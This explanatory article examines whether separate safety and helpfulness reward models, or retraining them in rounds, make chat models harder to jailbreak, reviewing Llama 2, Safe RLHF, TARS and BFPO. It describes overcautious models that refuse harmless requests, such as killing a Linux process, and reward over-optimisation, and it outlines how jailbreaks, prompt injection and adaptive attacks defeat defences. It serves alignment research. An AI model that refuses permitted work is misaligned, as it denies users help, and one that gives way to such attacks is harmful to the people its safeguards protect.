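# Separate safety and helpfulness reward models, and whether retraining them in rounds makes language models harder to jailbreak

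## Reward models, safety training and jailbreaks

In the last stage of training the language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, developers use reward models, which have learned to score how good an answer is. Some developers use one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. Some also retrain the reward models in rounds, with new data each time, because the chat model keeps changing. Does either practice make a chat model harder to jailbreak, that is, harder to manipulate into giving help that its developer trained it to refuse?

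Developers often combine separate safety and helpfulness reward models with retraining in rounds, so it is easy to credit one practice with the effects of the other. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes chat models that Meta trained with two reward models, which it retrained as weekly batches of data came in. A year earlier, Anthropic had retrained in rounds with a single reward model for both qualities (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Any safety gain in Llama 2 could therefore come from the separate reward models, the rounds of retraining, or simply the extra data.

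### From comparisons to a reward model

Training starts from a model that can only continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives such a model the beginning of a sentence about the US president in 2006, and the model continues with the name George W. Bush and then fragments about executive orders, online gambling law and the calendar. Developers first fine-tune the model on example questions with good answers, so that it responds like an assistant. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became standard, used about 10,000 such examples.

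Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. It has four steps:

1. The developer takes a prompt and samples two answers to it from the policy, which is the name for the language model in training.
2. A person compares the answers and marks the better one.
3. The developer fits a reward model to many such choices. This is another language model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is.
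4. The policy answers a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimiser adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the chat model. Touvron and colleagues replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number. They used a copy so that the reward model would have the same knowledge as the chat model, since a reward model with less knowledge might give high scores to invented facts.

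To turn choices into numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the gap between two scores, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The loss for one comparison, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice:

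loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. One answer gives the steps, the other only recommends a cleaner, and the annotator prefers the steps. If the reward model currently scores the steps at 1.2 and the recommendation at 0.2, the gap is 1, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Other gaps give other losses:

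| Score of chosen answer minus score of rejected answer | Predicted probability of the person's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap is one minus the probability that the reward model assigns to the preferred response. Pairs that the model ranks backwards therefore change it much more than pairs it already ranks correctly and confidently, which hardly change it.

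The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves every probability unchanged. A score of zero therefore has no fixed meaning and does not mark the border between safe and harmful. This is a limitation for safety because a comparison on its own shows only which answer is less bad, and both answers were unsafe in 35% of the safety comparisons that Touvron and colleagues collected. The choices are also noisy. Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time.

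### Training the policy against the score

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to raise the following quantity, averaged over a set of training prompts x and over the policy's own answers y:

r(x, y) − β × [log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives the answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability the starting model gave it. The term in brackets grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model would rarely have produced. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. β sets how much that movement reduces the reward. With β at 0.01, the value Touvron and colleagues used for their smaller models, an answer whose log-probability has risen by 20 loses 0.2 points of reward.

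The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement. If a model is trained against it for long enough, the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that help nobody and rare words that happen to score highly. Touvron and colleagues found that the penalty steadied training and reduced cases where the reward model scored highly answers that people rated poorly. Bai and colleagues, however, gave the penalty a weight of 0.001, suspected that it made little difference for most of training, and thought it might be unnecessary.

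Lambert derives the exact policy that would maximise this formula. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If β is 0.5 and a harmful answer scores two points below a refusal, the odds of the harmful answer against the refusal fall by a factor of about 55, but not to zero, so any harmful answer the starting model could give remains possible in the trained one. The objective also averages only over the developer's prompts, and people attempting jailbreaks look for prompts outside that set on which the odds of a harmful answer are still high.

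Developers mainly use two methods to optimise the policy against a reward model. In rejection sampling, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring one as if a person had written it as an example. Sampling more answers per prompt gives the policy a better one to learn from. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) works in smaller steps. The policy writes an answer, and the optimiser makes its words more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. PPO also limits the size of each step. With Meta's setting of 0.2, once a word has become 20% more likely than it was when the policy wrote the answer, raising its probability further no longer improves the training objective. Each new batch of answers in PPO comes from the updated policy, whereas a rejection-sampling stage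 draws all its answers from the policy as it was at the start. Meta used rejection sampling alone for its early versions and later followed it with PPO.

Whichever method the developer picks, human judgement enters this step only through the reward model. If the reward model scores a harmful answer as harmless, the optimiser will make the language model more likely to give that answer.

In AI feedback, a language model compares answers in place of a human annotator, often using written principles. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the method that started the practice on a large scale, gave a feedback model a prompt, two answers and some principles, and had it choose between the answers. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent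 but have their own biases. This consistency has a drawback for safety training, because a feedback model that fails to detect a kind of harm will mislabel it repeatedly.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and the refusal

Bai and colleagues largely let their crowdworkers decide what helpfulness and harmlessness meant. In some conversations, the workers asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful answer. In others, they red-teamed the model, deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and chose the more harmful answer to see how far it would go. Touvron and colleagues gave annotators firmer guidelines. Helpfulness meant how well an answer fulfils the request and supplies the information asked for, and safety meant whether it breaks Meta's rules on unsafe content. They give the example of detailed bomb-making instructions, which could count as helpful but are unsafe.

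Bai and colleagues note that replying "I can't answer that" to red-team prompts is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. The policy only has to learn which requests look dangerous. The same reply is useless to someone asking how to remove wine from a carpet, and learning to recognise dangerous requests doesn't teach the policy the steps. Harmlessness is therefore the easier score to raise, and an optimiser will raise it through refusals if the training mix allows it.

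Many of Anthropic's early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, for instance advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. They also blamed their data, which contained almost no examples of a good reply late in a hostile exchange because the red-teamers always continued the conversation from the more harmful answer. They wanted a model that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

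The episode also shows that a low rate of harmful answers is weak evidence by itself, because a model that refuses every request would never give a harmful answer, even to a jailbreak prompt.

### What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation designed to get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A plain harmful request does not count, because safety training should at least teach the model to refuse those. A jailbreak might disguise the request, give a pretext for it or build up to it over several turns, so that the model responds as it would to a legitimate request.

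Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection by whose intentions the attack defeats. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user, for example by planting instructions in a document so that the user's assistant leaks private data or sends an unauthorised email. A safety score that penalises help with harmful requests is directly relevant to jailbreaks, but much less relevant to prompt injections, because the injected instruction may be for an ordinary action such as sending an email.

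The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful answer. A person or an automatic grader has to judge whether each answer is harmful. An automatic grader can be wrong, and an attack can fool it without getting anything useful out of the model, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### Four meanings of "robust"

Developers and researchers use the word "robust" for at least four different achievements, each harder than the one before it:

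1. Robustness on a fixed set: the model gives fewer harmful answers than before to a list of prompts that somebody wrote in advance. Touvron and colleagues, for example, had human raters look for safety violations in answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts.
2. Robustness to familiar attacks: the model holds out against new prompts of the types that its developer used in training.
3. Robustness to new attacks: it also holds out against types of attack that were absent from training.
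4. Robustness to an adaptive attacker: it holds out against somebody who studies this particular model and its defences, watches what fails, changes the approach and keeps going until a stated budget runs out.

The definition of robustness should include the attacker's budget, because a claim of robustness means little without it. A model may resist a person who spends an afternoon on a free account but not a laboratory with a copy of its weights. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, includes attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: the attacker may have the whole model, including its weights; may see only its outputs and their probabilities; or may see only the text, like an ordinary user. The budget also includes the number of attempts and the computing power available.

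An invented example shows how much the meanings of "robust" can differ. A developer keeps a list of 1,000 harmful requests, some stated plainly and some disguised in ways that circulated online last year. The model answers 200 of them before safety training and 10 afterwards, so its attack success rate falls from 20% to 1%, and it is much more robust on this fixed set. The developer then hires a tester with text-only access, who gets 300 attempts at each of 50 requests from the list that the model now refuses. The tester notices which phrasings get a flat refusal and which get a hesitant partial answer, and builds the next attempt on the partial answers. By the end the tester has obtained answers to 45 of the 50 requests, so 1% and 90% are both correct attack success rates for the same model, the first on the fixed list and the second against a tester who adapts.

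Part of the difference comes from repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. The rest comes from attackers learning between attempts, which a fixed list of prompts can't reproduce.

Real defences have shown gaps of this size. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They tuned their methods to each defence, including automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human participants, and got success rates above 90% for most of them. Two of the prompt injection defences let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's ready-made attacks but more than 95% of the attacks from an adaptive search.

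These results are strong evidence against trusting fixed lists, and weaker evidence about anything else. The 12 defences were mostly additions to an existing model or system, such as special instructions or further training on known attacks, rather than the ordinary RLHF of a chat model. Nasr and colleagues also deliberately allowed themselves a great deal of computing power, to find out whether a defence works at all rather than how hard it is to break. They argue that a defence should not count as secure in the way that cryptography is if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. That seems right as a standard for security, but a developer may still care a lot about making an attack take a day instead of five minutes, since most people who would misuse a chat model have no cluster.

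Retraining in rounds can meet some of the four meanings of "harder to jailbreak" more easily than others. Each round can add examples of the attacks that red-teamers have just found, so retraining should bring some progress against familiar attacks. Progress against new attacks or an adaptive attacker requires the policy to learn something more general than the examples.

### The model and the product around it

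Lambert notes that modern chat applications add safety filters around the model. These are separate classifiers, such as Llama Guard and WildGuard, that check the prompts going in and the responses coming out. A jailbreak of such an application has to get past the filters as well as the model.

Suppose 30 out of 100 attacks succeed against a model without its output filter, and the filter blocks 27 of those 30 answers. The product's attack success rate is then 3%. The developer retrains the reward models, and only 20 attacks succeed against the new model. If the filter still blocks 90% of the harmful answers, the product's rate falls to 2%, a change that a small test would miss. If the developer improved only the filter, an outsider would also see a safer product, even though the model itself had not improved.

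The difference between safety training and a separate filter matters when a company publishes a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 2. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can choose whether to use a filter, so safety training is the only protection certain to come with the weights.

The cause of unwanted refusals is also hard to identify. Llama 2's chat model became notorious for refusing to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process, and many people took this as proof of too much RLHF. Lambert thinks this explanation is too simple, because refusals also depend on the settings in which a model runs, such as the system prompt, the instructions a product places before every conversation. Separate reward models and repeated rounds of training change only the model itself. To measure their effect, a tester has to attack the model without its filters, or keep the filters and system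 prompt the same before and after retraining.

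## Why safety and helpfulness are scored separately

A developer can keep safety and helpfulness apart at four points in training, and researchers use the word "separate" for any of them:

1. Separate prompts: one set contains ordinary requests and the other contains harmful or red-team requests.
2. Separate labels: annotators say which of two answers is more helpful and which is safer, instead of giving one overall verdict.
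3. Separate reward models: two models with their own weights each return their own number.
4. Separate terms in the training objective: the formula that trains the policy has one part for safety and another for helpfulness, so the developer can change the balance without retraining a reward model.

A developer might collect separate labels for safety and helpfulness and still train one reward model on all of them. An experiment that changes several parts of a method at once can't show which change made the policy safer.

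Safety and helpfulness are scored separately because they sometimes conflict. A more complete plan for a bank robbery, for instance, is both more helpful and more harmful. An annotator who must pick the better answer overall has to weigh the harm against the help, and another annotator may weigh them differently.

### One reward model for both

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had workers judge helpfulness and safety in different conversations, with separate prompts and labels, so no pair of answers was labelled for both. They then trained a single reward model on the combined data.

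Bai and colleagues measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness data by training reward models on mixtures of the two, ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10 percentage points. Every mixture had 42,000 comparisons, so none benefited from extra data. They repeated this at several model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The reward models trained on only one kind of data scored far below chance on the other.

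A reward model with no information about harm would get about half of the harmlessness comparisons right by chance. A model that scores far below half must have learned a rule that favors the more harmful answer. That rule is probably to prefer the answer that does more of what the user asked, which works for ordinary requests but picks the worse answer when a user asks for help robbing a bank. Consistent with this, Bai and colleagues found that policies trained only for helpfulness were far easier to red-team than policies trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

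The same pattern appeared in SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model that neither Anthropic nor Meta built. Touvron and colleagues tested it to compare it with their own. It chose the right answer in 66.8% of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons but only 34.2% of the harmlessness ones.

Mixing the data was enough to solve this problem. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on both kinds may in effect first classify the conversation and then score the answer by the standard that fits. Larger models did this better, and the exact mixture mattered less to them. A second experiment kept the data fixed and changed the weight λ on the harmlessness part of the loss:

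total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter model. Accuracy here means the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the annotator's preferred answer higher. Average accuracy across helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was highest with λ at 2 or 3, probably because the extra weight made up for the smaller number of harmlessness comparisons in the dataset.

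These results are a good argument for a single large reward model. If the conflict shrinks with size, a developer can reduce it by using a bigger model instead of adding a second one. A model that has to do well on both kinds of data must also learn to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones, a distinction that jailbreaks obscure. A model trained only on red-team conversations could instead just prefer refusals. A single model also costs less to retrain and run.

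Combining safety and helpfulness in one reward model also has drawbacks. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on helpfulness alone predicted human choices with well-calibrated probabilities, while those trained on both kinds of data were slightly under-confident. A single score also doesn't show whether an answer scored badly because it was harmful or because it was useless, and a developer who wants a different balance has to train the reward model again. The experiments measured agreement with Anthropic's own workers on held-out comparisons, so they don't show which design protects better against jailbreaks.

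### Llama 2's two reward models

Touvron and colleagues cited the conflict Anthropic had found between helpfulness and safety, but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that a single reward model would struggle to judge both well, because it would have to tell adversarial prompts from safe ones as well as rank the answers.

When collecting safety comparisons, Meta's annotators focused on adversarial prompts and also labeled each answer safe or unsafe. The preferred answer was safe and the rejected one unsafe in only 18% of the comparisons. Both answers were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in the rest. Touvron and colleagues excluded every pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because they believed safer answers would also be better.

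Each reward model was trained partly on the other's kind of data. The safety reward model learned from Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, with helpfulness data making up 10% of the mixture. The helpfulness data especially improved its accuracy on pairs in which both answers were safe. The helpfulness reward model learned from all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus a sample of Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets. This probably explains why it did not fall below chance on safety, as Anthropic's helpfulness-only models had.

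Meta's annotators also recorded how much better the preferred answer was, on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". To use this information, Touvron and colleagues added a margin m to the standard loss:

loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m))]

In one version, the margin m was 1 for pairs rated "significantly better" and 0 for those rated "negligibly better". When the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. In a test, this version raised the helpfulness reward model's accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%. A version with margins up to 3 reached 62.9%. It did slightly better on clear-cut pairs and slightly worse on close ones. The margin also pushed scores towards the two extremes, which Touvron and colleagues noted as a possible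 problem for PPO.

The safety reward model also used a loss term based on the safe and unsafe labels. This term raised accuracy on the safety test only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but it raised the share of unsafe answers scored below the midpoint of the scale from 73.0% to 90.4%. The second gain is useful for safety training because comparisons alone don't set a boundary between safe and unsafe answers. However, it comes from the extra labels, which a developer could also use to train a single reward model.

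Here is how often each of the final reward models agreed with Meta's annotators:

| Test comparisons | Safety reward model | Helpfulness reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, all pairs | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety, "significantly better" pairs | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Safety, "negligibly better" or unsure pairs | 55.3% | 54.5% |
| Helpfulness, all pairs | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness, "significantly better" pairs | 64.6% | 80.7% |

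On safety data, the safety reward model beat the helpfulness reward model by only 1.7 percentage points. Its lead would have been 0.9 points without the extra loss term, which uses the safe and unsafe labels, so about half the lead came from those labels. Specialisation made a bigger difference on helpfulness data, where the safety reward model trailed by 7 points.

The results are more favourable on the clear-cut safety pairs, where the safety reward model got 5.7% wrong and the helpfulness reward model got 10.1% wrong. The safety model therefore made over 40% fewer errors. Touvron and colleagues consider accuracy on clear-cut pairs the most important for improving the policy, which is plausible because a mistake between two nearly equal answers does little damage.

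None of these figures compares two reward models with one trained on all the data. The closest substitute is the helpfulness reward model, which learned from both kinds of data and scored 62.8% on safety and 63.2% on helpfulness. Adding the safety reward model raised the safety score by 1.7 points and didn't improve the helpfulness score. A single model with a better data mixture and the extra loss term might have closed part of that gap.

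A developer can learn more about an answer from two scores than from one. Touvron and colleagues give the example of an answer explaining how Ponzi schemes work and how their organisers set them up, which scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help a car dealer cheat customers scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. If a single reward model gave both answers a middling score, the developer could not use it to tell them apart. Under Meta's rule for combining the scores, this information determined which of the two should count.

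### Asking annotators two questions

The evidence for separate labels is more direct. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers first to mark each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The workers then ranked the same answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, ignoring the other quality each time. Unlike in Anthropic's data, every pair received both rankings.

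For comparison, Dai and colleagues also had workers give one overall preference. Workers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% on the overall preference. Random choices between two answers would agree half the time, so the separate questions produced considerably more agreement beyond chance. Researchers also checked a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90% of those from the separate questions, but fewer than 80% of those from the single question.

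Cleaner labels should help any reward model, including a single one trained on both rankings. But workers can agree on a wrong label, as they would if a disguised request fooled all of them in the same way.

Dai and colleagues then tested whether separating the scores also affected the trained policy. They collected overall preferences for the answers from their first round, trained one reward model on those preferences and ran ordinary PPO. The resulting policy was notably more helpful than the starting model, Alpaca-7B, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. GPT-4 judged both policies by comparing their answers with Alpaca-7B's.

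That result supports the Safe RLHF method as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the separate reward models contributed. The Safe RLHF policy was trained with separate labels, a helpfulness reward model, a cost model that also learned from the safe and unsafe labels, and an objective that adjusted the weight on safety during training. The single-preference policy had none of these, and any one of them could account for much of the difference.

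Some of the same researchers later released *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a larger dataset that allows a closer comparison. It contains 166,800 preference labels, both separate and overall, produced by people and AI together. The researchers generated the answers with three versions of Alpaca, built on successive generations of Meta's Llama models, and then trained those models on the data. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each trained model beat the same model before this training on harmlessness. It also includes models trained on BeaverTails, an older dataset with separate labels.

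| Starting model | BeaverTails, separate labels | PKU-SafeRLHF, overall label | PKU-SafeRLHF, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 83.7% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 63.8% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 77.1% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

With the new data, separate labels improved harmlessness by more than 5 points for two of the models and by almost nothing for the third. Helpfulness rose by 3 to 6 points for all three. But Ji and colleagues used ordinary RLHF with the overall labels and Safe RLHF with the separate ones, so they changed both the training algorithm and the labels, as in the earlier experiment.

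The BeaverTails results suggest that the choice of data can matter more than whether safety and helpfulness are scored separately. For every starting model, overall labels on the new dataset gave a safer policy than separate labels on the old one, and for Alpaca2 the difference was almost 25 points. This may be because the answers in the new dataset came from the models that Ji and colleagues were training.

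### Split and single rewards under attack

Win rates against a starting model are a weak guide to jailbreak resistance. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested resistance more directly by training some policies with split rewards and others with a single reward, then attacking them with jailbreaks. Their method, TARS, teaches a model to reason in writing before it answers. They briefly fine-tuned a small chat model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on reasoning examples from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They then applied reinforcement learning with 2,000 prompts, which included harmful requests, ordinary requests and harmless requests that look dangerous.

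In TARS, the type of prompt determines which reward the policy receives:

- For a harmful prompt, OpenAI's moderation classifier rates the answer from 0 to 1 on several kinds of harm. If the highest rating is below 0.1, the reward is 1. Otherwise it is 1 minus the highest rating, so a rating of 0.3 gives a reward of 0.7.
- For a harmless prompt, a public general-purpose reward model called GRM scores how well the answer does the task, and a formula converts the score to a number between 0 and 1.

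The reward falls to zero if the answer breaks the required reasoning format. Kim and colleagues trained policies with five different shares of harmful prompts, from 10% to 90%. A larger share made the policy safer but also more likely to refuse.

Kim and colleagues tested attacks using 400 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard jailbreak test, and four automated methods. Two of these, GCG and AutoDAN, had access to the model's weights, while PAIR and PAP worked only through text. All except PAP adapted their prompts to the model under attack, so the tests went beyond a fixed list of prompts, but each attack lasted only one turn. They measured false refusals with XSTest, a set of safe requests that look dangerous.

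The ablation, an experiment that changes parts of a method to see what they contribute, started with only harmful prompts and only the safety reward. The reward quickly levelled off, the answers became short and the policy defaulted to refusing, even when a request was harmless. Kim and colleagues then compared two remedies. The split reward added harmless prompts and scored the answers to them with GRM, a general reward. The other remedy kept the harmful prompts and used GRM as the single reward for the answers to them.

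The two remedies produced curves that lay close together. A third version, in which GRM scored the harmful prompts and harmless prompts made up half of the mixture, gave a curve that Kim and colleagues call "shifted but equivalent". The advantage of the split reward was that changing the share of harmful prompts could produce safer policies than the single reward did, though those policies refused more often. The ablation mainly supports the claim that split rewards offer more settings along roughly the same trade-off between safety and refusal, which is weaker than the paper's claim elsewhere that they improve the trade-off.

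Other parts of the method made a larger difference. When half of the training prompts were harmful, the TARS policy withstood 94.45% of PAIR attacks in which its reasoning format stayed intact, compared with 72.97% for a policy that had only imitated reasoning examples. A policy trained by reinforcement learning with the same split reward but without written reasoning also had a worse trade-off than TARS, so split rewards alone can't explain the method's overall advantage.

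The ablation has several confounds. The first two remedies differ in their prompts as well as their rewards, and Kim and colleagues' other results show that the prompt mixture has a strong effect. The moderation classifier and GRM differ in their input as well as their purpose, since the classifier takes only the answer and GRM takes both the prompt and the answer. A different safety reward model might have done better or worse for reasons unrelated to the split. All the policies had only 1.5 billion parameters, and Kim and colleagues did not retrain the reward models as the policy changed.

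TARS also gives each answer only one of the two scores, whereas Llama 2's two reward models can both score any answer. In TARS, a refusal of a harmful request earns nothing extra for explaining the problem or offering a safe alternative, and answers to prompts in the harmless set never receive the safety reward. The ablation is therefore better evidence about choosing a reward by prompt type than about giving every answer two scores. Still, it is the closest of these experiments to a test against jailbreaks, and it showed little extra protection at a given refusal rate.

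### Combining the labels without reward models

Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* that a single preference objective can replace two reward models. Their method, BFPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a reward model. The best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), so the difference between two answers' rewards determines how much the odds between them should change. A developer can therefore train the policy directly to make that change.

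BFPO calculates that amount from two kinds of label: which answer is more helpful, and whether each answer is safe. It uses a target of 1.5 if the more helpful answer is safe, and then subtracts 0.5 if the less helpful answer is safe. There are four possible results:

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Harmful | 1.5 |
| Safe | Safe | 1.0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | 0 |
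| Harmful | Safe | −0.5 |

The target divided by β is the intended change in the logarithm of the odds of the more helpful answer. If β is 0.5, the target in the first row raises those odds by a factor of about 20, while the target in the last row lowers them by a factor of about 2.7 because the more helpful answer there is the harmful one. In practice, Zhang and colleagues shift all four targets by a constant so that a pair of harmful answers does not have a target of zero.

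They proved that this objective has the same best policy as RLHF with a particular combined reward, which multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score. In principle, then, that form of reward doesn't require two reward models. But the proof is about the ideal policy, and a real training run with limited data may fall well short of it.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral, an open-weight language model. DPO on helpfulness data alone gave a safety score of 62.94 on tasks where the model wrote its own answers. Adding safety data but treating both kinds of preference alike lowered the score to 39.71. BFPO scored 95.24, close to the 96.91 of a model trained only on safety data. BFPO's helpfulness score was 13.33, compared with 4.34 for the safety-only model.

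A baseline that combined several rewards scored 64.88 on safety and 10.83 on helpfulness. BFPO clearly beat it, but the baseline was barely safer than the model trained on helpfulness alone, so it may be a poor stand-in for a carefully built system such as Meta's. IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss, scored 89.76 on safety and 13.15 on helpfulness. BFPO also uses a squared loss, which may explain much of its lead over DPO. These benchmark scores don't show how well BFPO would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

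BFPO still depends on separate labels, because without the safe and unsafe labels it could not reverse the preference when the more helpful answer is harmful. This dependence and the agreement figures from Dai and colleagues make separate labels easier to defend than separate reward models. Zhang and colleagues object to a safety reward model mainly because of its cost. Training one requires enough unsafe answers from the particular model being trained, and developers often have to pay red-teamers to find them.

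## How two scores become one reward

An optimiser can raise only one number, so a developer with two reward models needs a rule for turning their scores into one reward. The rule determines how far extra helpfulness can make up for harm. Developers use it only in training, so it affects jailbreaks only through what the policy has learned. They have used four main kinds of rule: a gate that picks one score, a weighted sum, a limit on average harm, and multiplication.

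### Llama 2's gate

For PPO training, Meta tagged the prompts that might draw unsafe answers. With S for the safety score and H for the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, the reward for an answer was:

- S, if the prompt had a tag or S was below 0.15
- H, in every other case

The reward for answering a tagged prompt therefore doesn't depend on helpfulness, while for an untagged prompt, making the answer safer doesn't increase the reward once the safety score reaches 0.15.

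Meta then applied the logit function, log(p / (1 − p)), and rescaled the results to a standard mean and spread. This made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the KL penalty. The logit function keeps scores in the same order but stretches differences near 0 and 1. Before rescaling, 0.90 becomes 2.2 and 0.98 becomes 3.9.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (precision), but only 55% of the unsafe answers scored below it (recall). When an unsafe answer to an untagged prompt scores above the threshold, its reward depends on helpfulness alone, so a complete set of harmful instructions may get a high reward. The miss rate on untagged prompts could be quite different from the test set's 45%, because that set focused on adversarial prompts, many of which would probably have been tagged in training. A higher threshold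 would catch more unsafe answers but also more harmless ones, whose helpfulness would then not count toward the reward.

Tagging a prompt as risky closes this gap, because the safety score then counts whatever its value. But someone must first notice that the prompt is risky, which disguising the request is meant to prevent.

The gate also treats scores from two different models as if they were on the same scale. Suppose the language model gives two answers to an untagged prompt, a harmful one with a safety score of 0.14 and a flat refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.10. These scores become the rewards, so training favours the harmful answer even though the safety reward model flagged it.

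The gate has the opposite fault on tagged prompts, because a flat refusal usually looks at least as safe as a careful answer that offers an alternative. *SafeSearch* (2025), which trains language models that search for information, avoids this problem. It also chooses the reward by type of prompt, but on risky prompts it gives unsafe answers a negative score and scores safe ones for helpfulness, so the policy can get a higher reward for a helpful safe answer than for a flat refusal.

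### A fixed weighted sum

The simplest way to count both scores for every answer is to add them, with a weight w on safety:

reward = H + w × S

The weight w sets how much helpfulness must rise to offset a loss in safety. A safety loss of 0.1 requires a helpfulness gain of 0.1 when w is 1, and a gain of 0.5 when w is 5.

Adding the two scores sets no minimum for safety, so a sufficiently helpful answer can get the higher reward even when the safety reward model scores it as harmful. With the safety weight w at 1, a harmful answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.05 for safety gets 0.95, while a curt refusal that scores 0 and 0.9 gets 0.90. Doubling w fixes this case, because the refusal then gets 1.8 and the harmful answer gets 1.0.

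Setting the safety weight w too high causes false refusals. For example, suppose a good answer to a harmless question scores 0.9 for both helpfulness and safety, while a refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.98 for safety. The refusal gets the higher reward once w exceeds 10, because its 0.08 lead in safety, multiplied by w, is then larger than the answer's 0.8 lead in helpfulness.

Some recent methods adjust the balance between safety and helpfulness for each prompt. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses points set by hand. A safe answer to a harmful prompt earns 1.5, while on merely sensitive prompts safety earns 0.5 and complying with the request earns 1.0. *Pragma-VL* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, trains one reward model with separate outputs for helpfulness and safety and balances them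 according to the context of the query. Both approaches should reduce false refusals, but they make the reward depend on judging the prompt correctly, which is harder when the user has disguised the request.

Developers can also keep the rewards separate and combine policies instead, as *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) proposes. They still have to choose a balance, but between policies rather than scores.

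### A limit on average cost

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues set a limit on harm and let training find how much weight to give harm relative to helpfulness. A limit requires a score with a meaningful zero, which ordinary comparisons between answers don't provide. Their cost model is a safety reward model with the sign reversed, so higher scores mean more harmful answers, and zero marks the border between safe and harmful.

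For a pair in which annotators ranked answer A as more harmful than answer B, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s_A × C(A)) − log σ(s_B × C(B))

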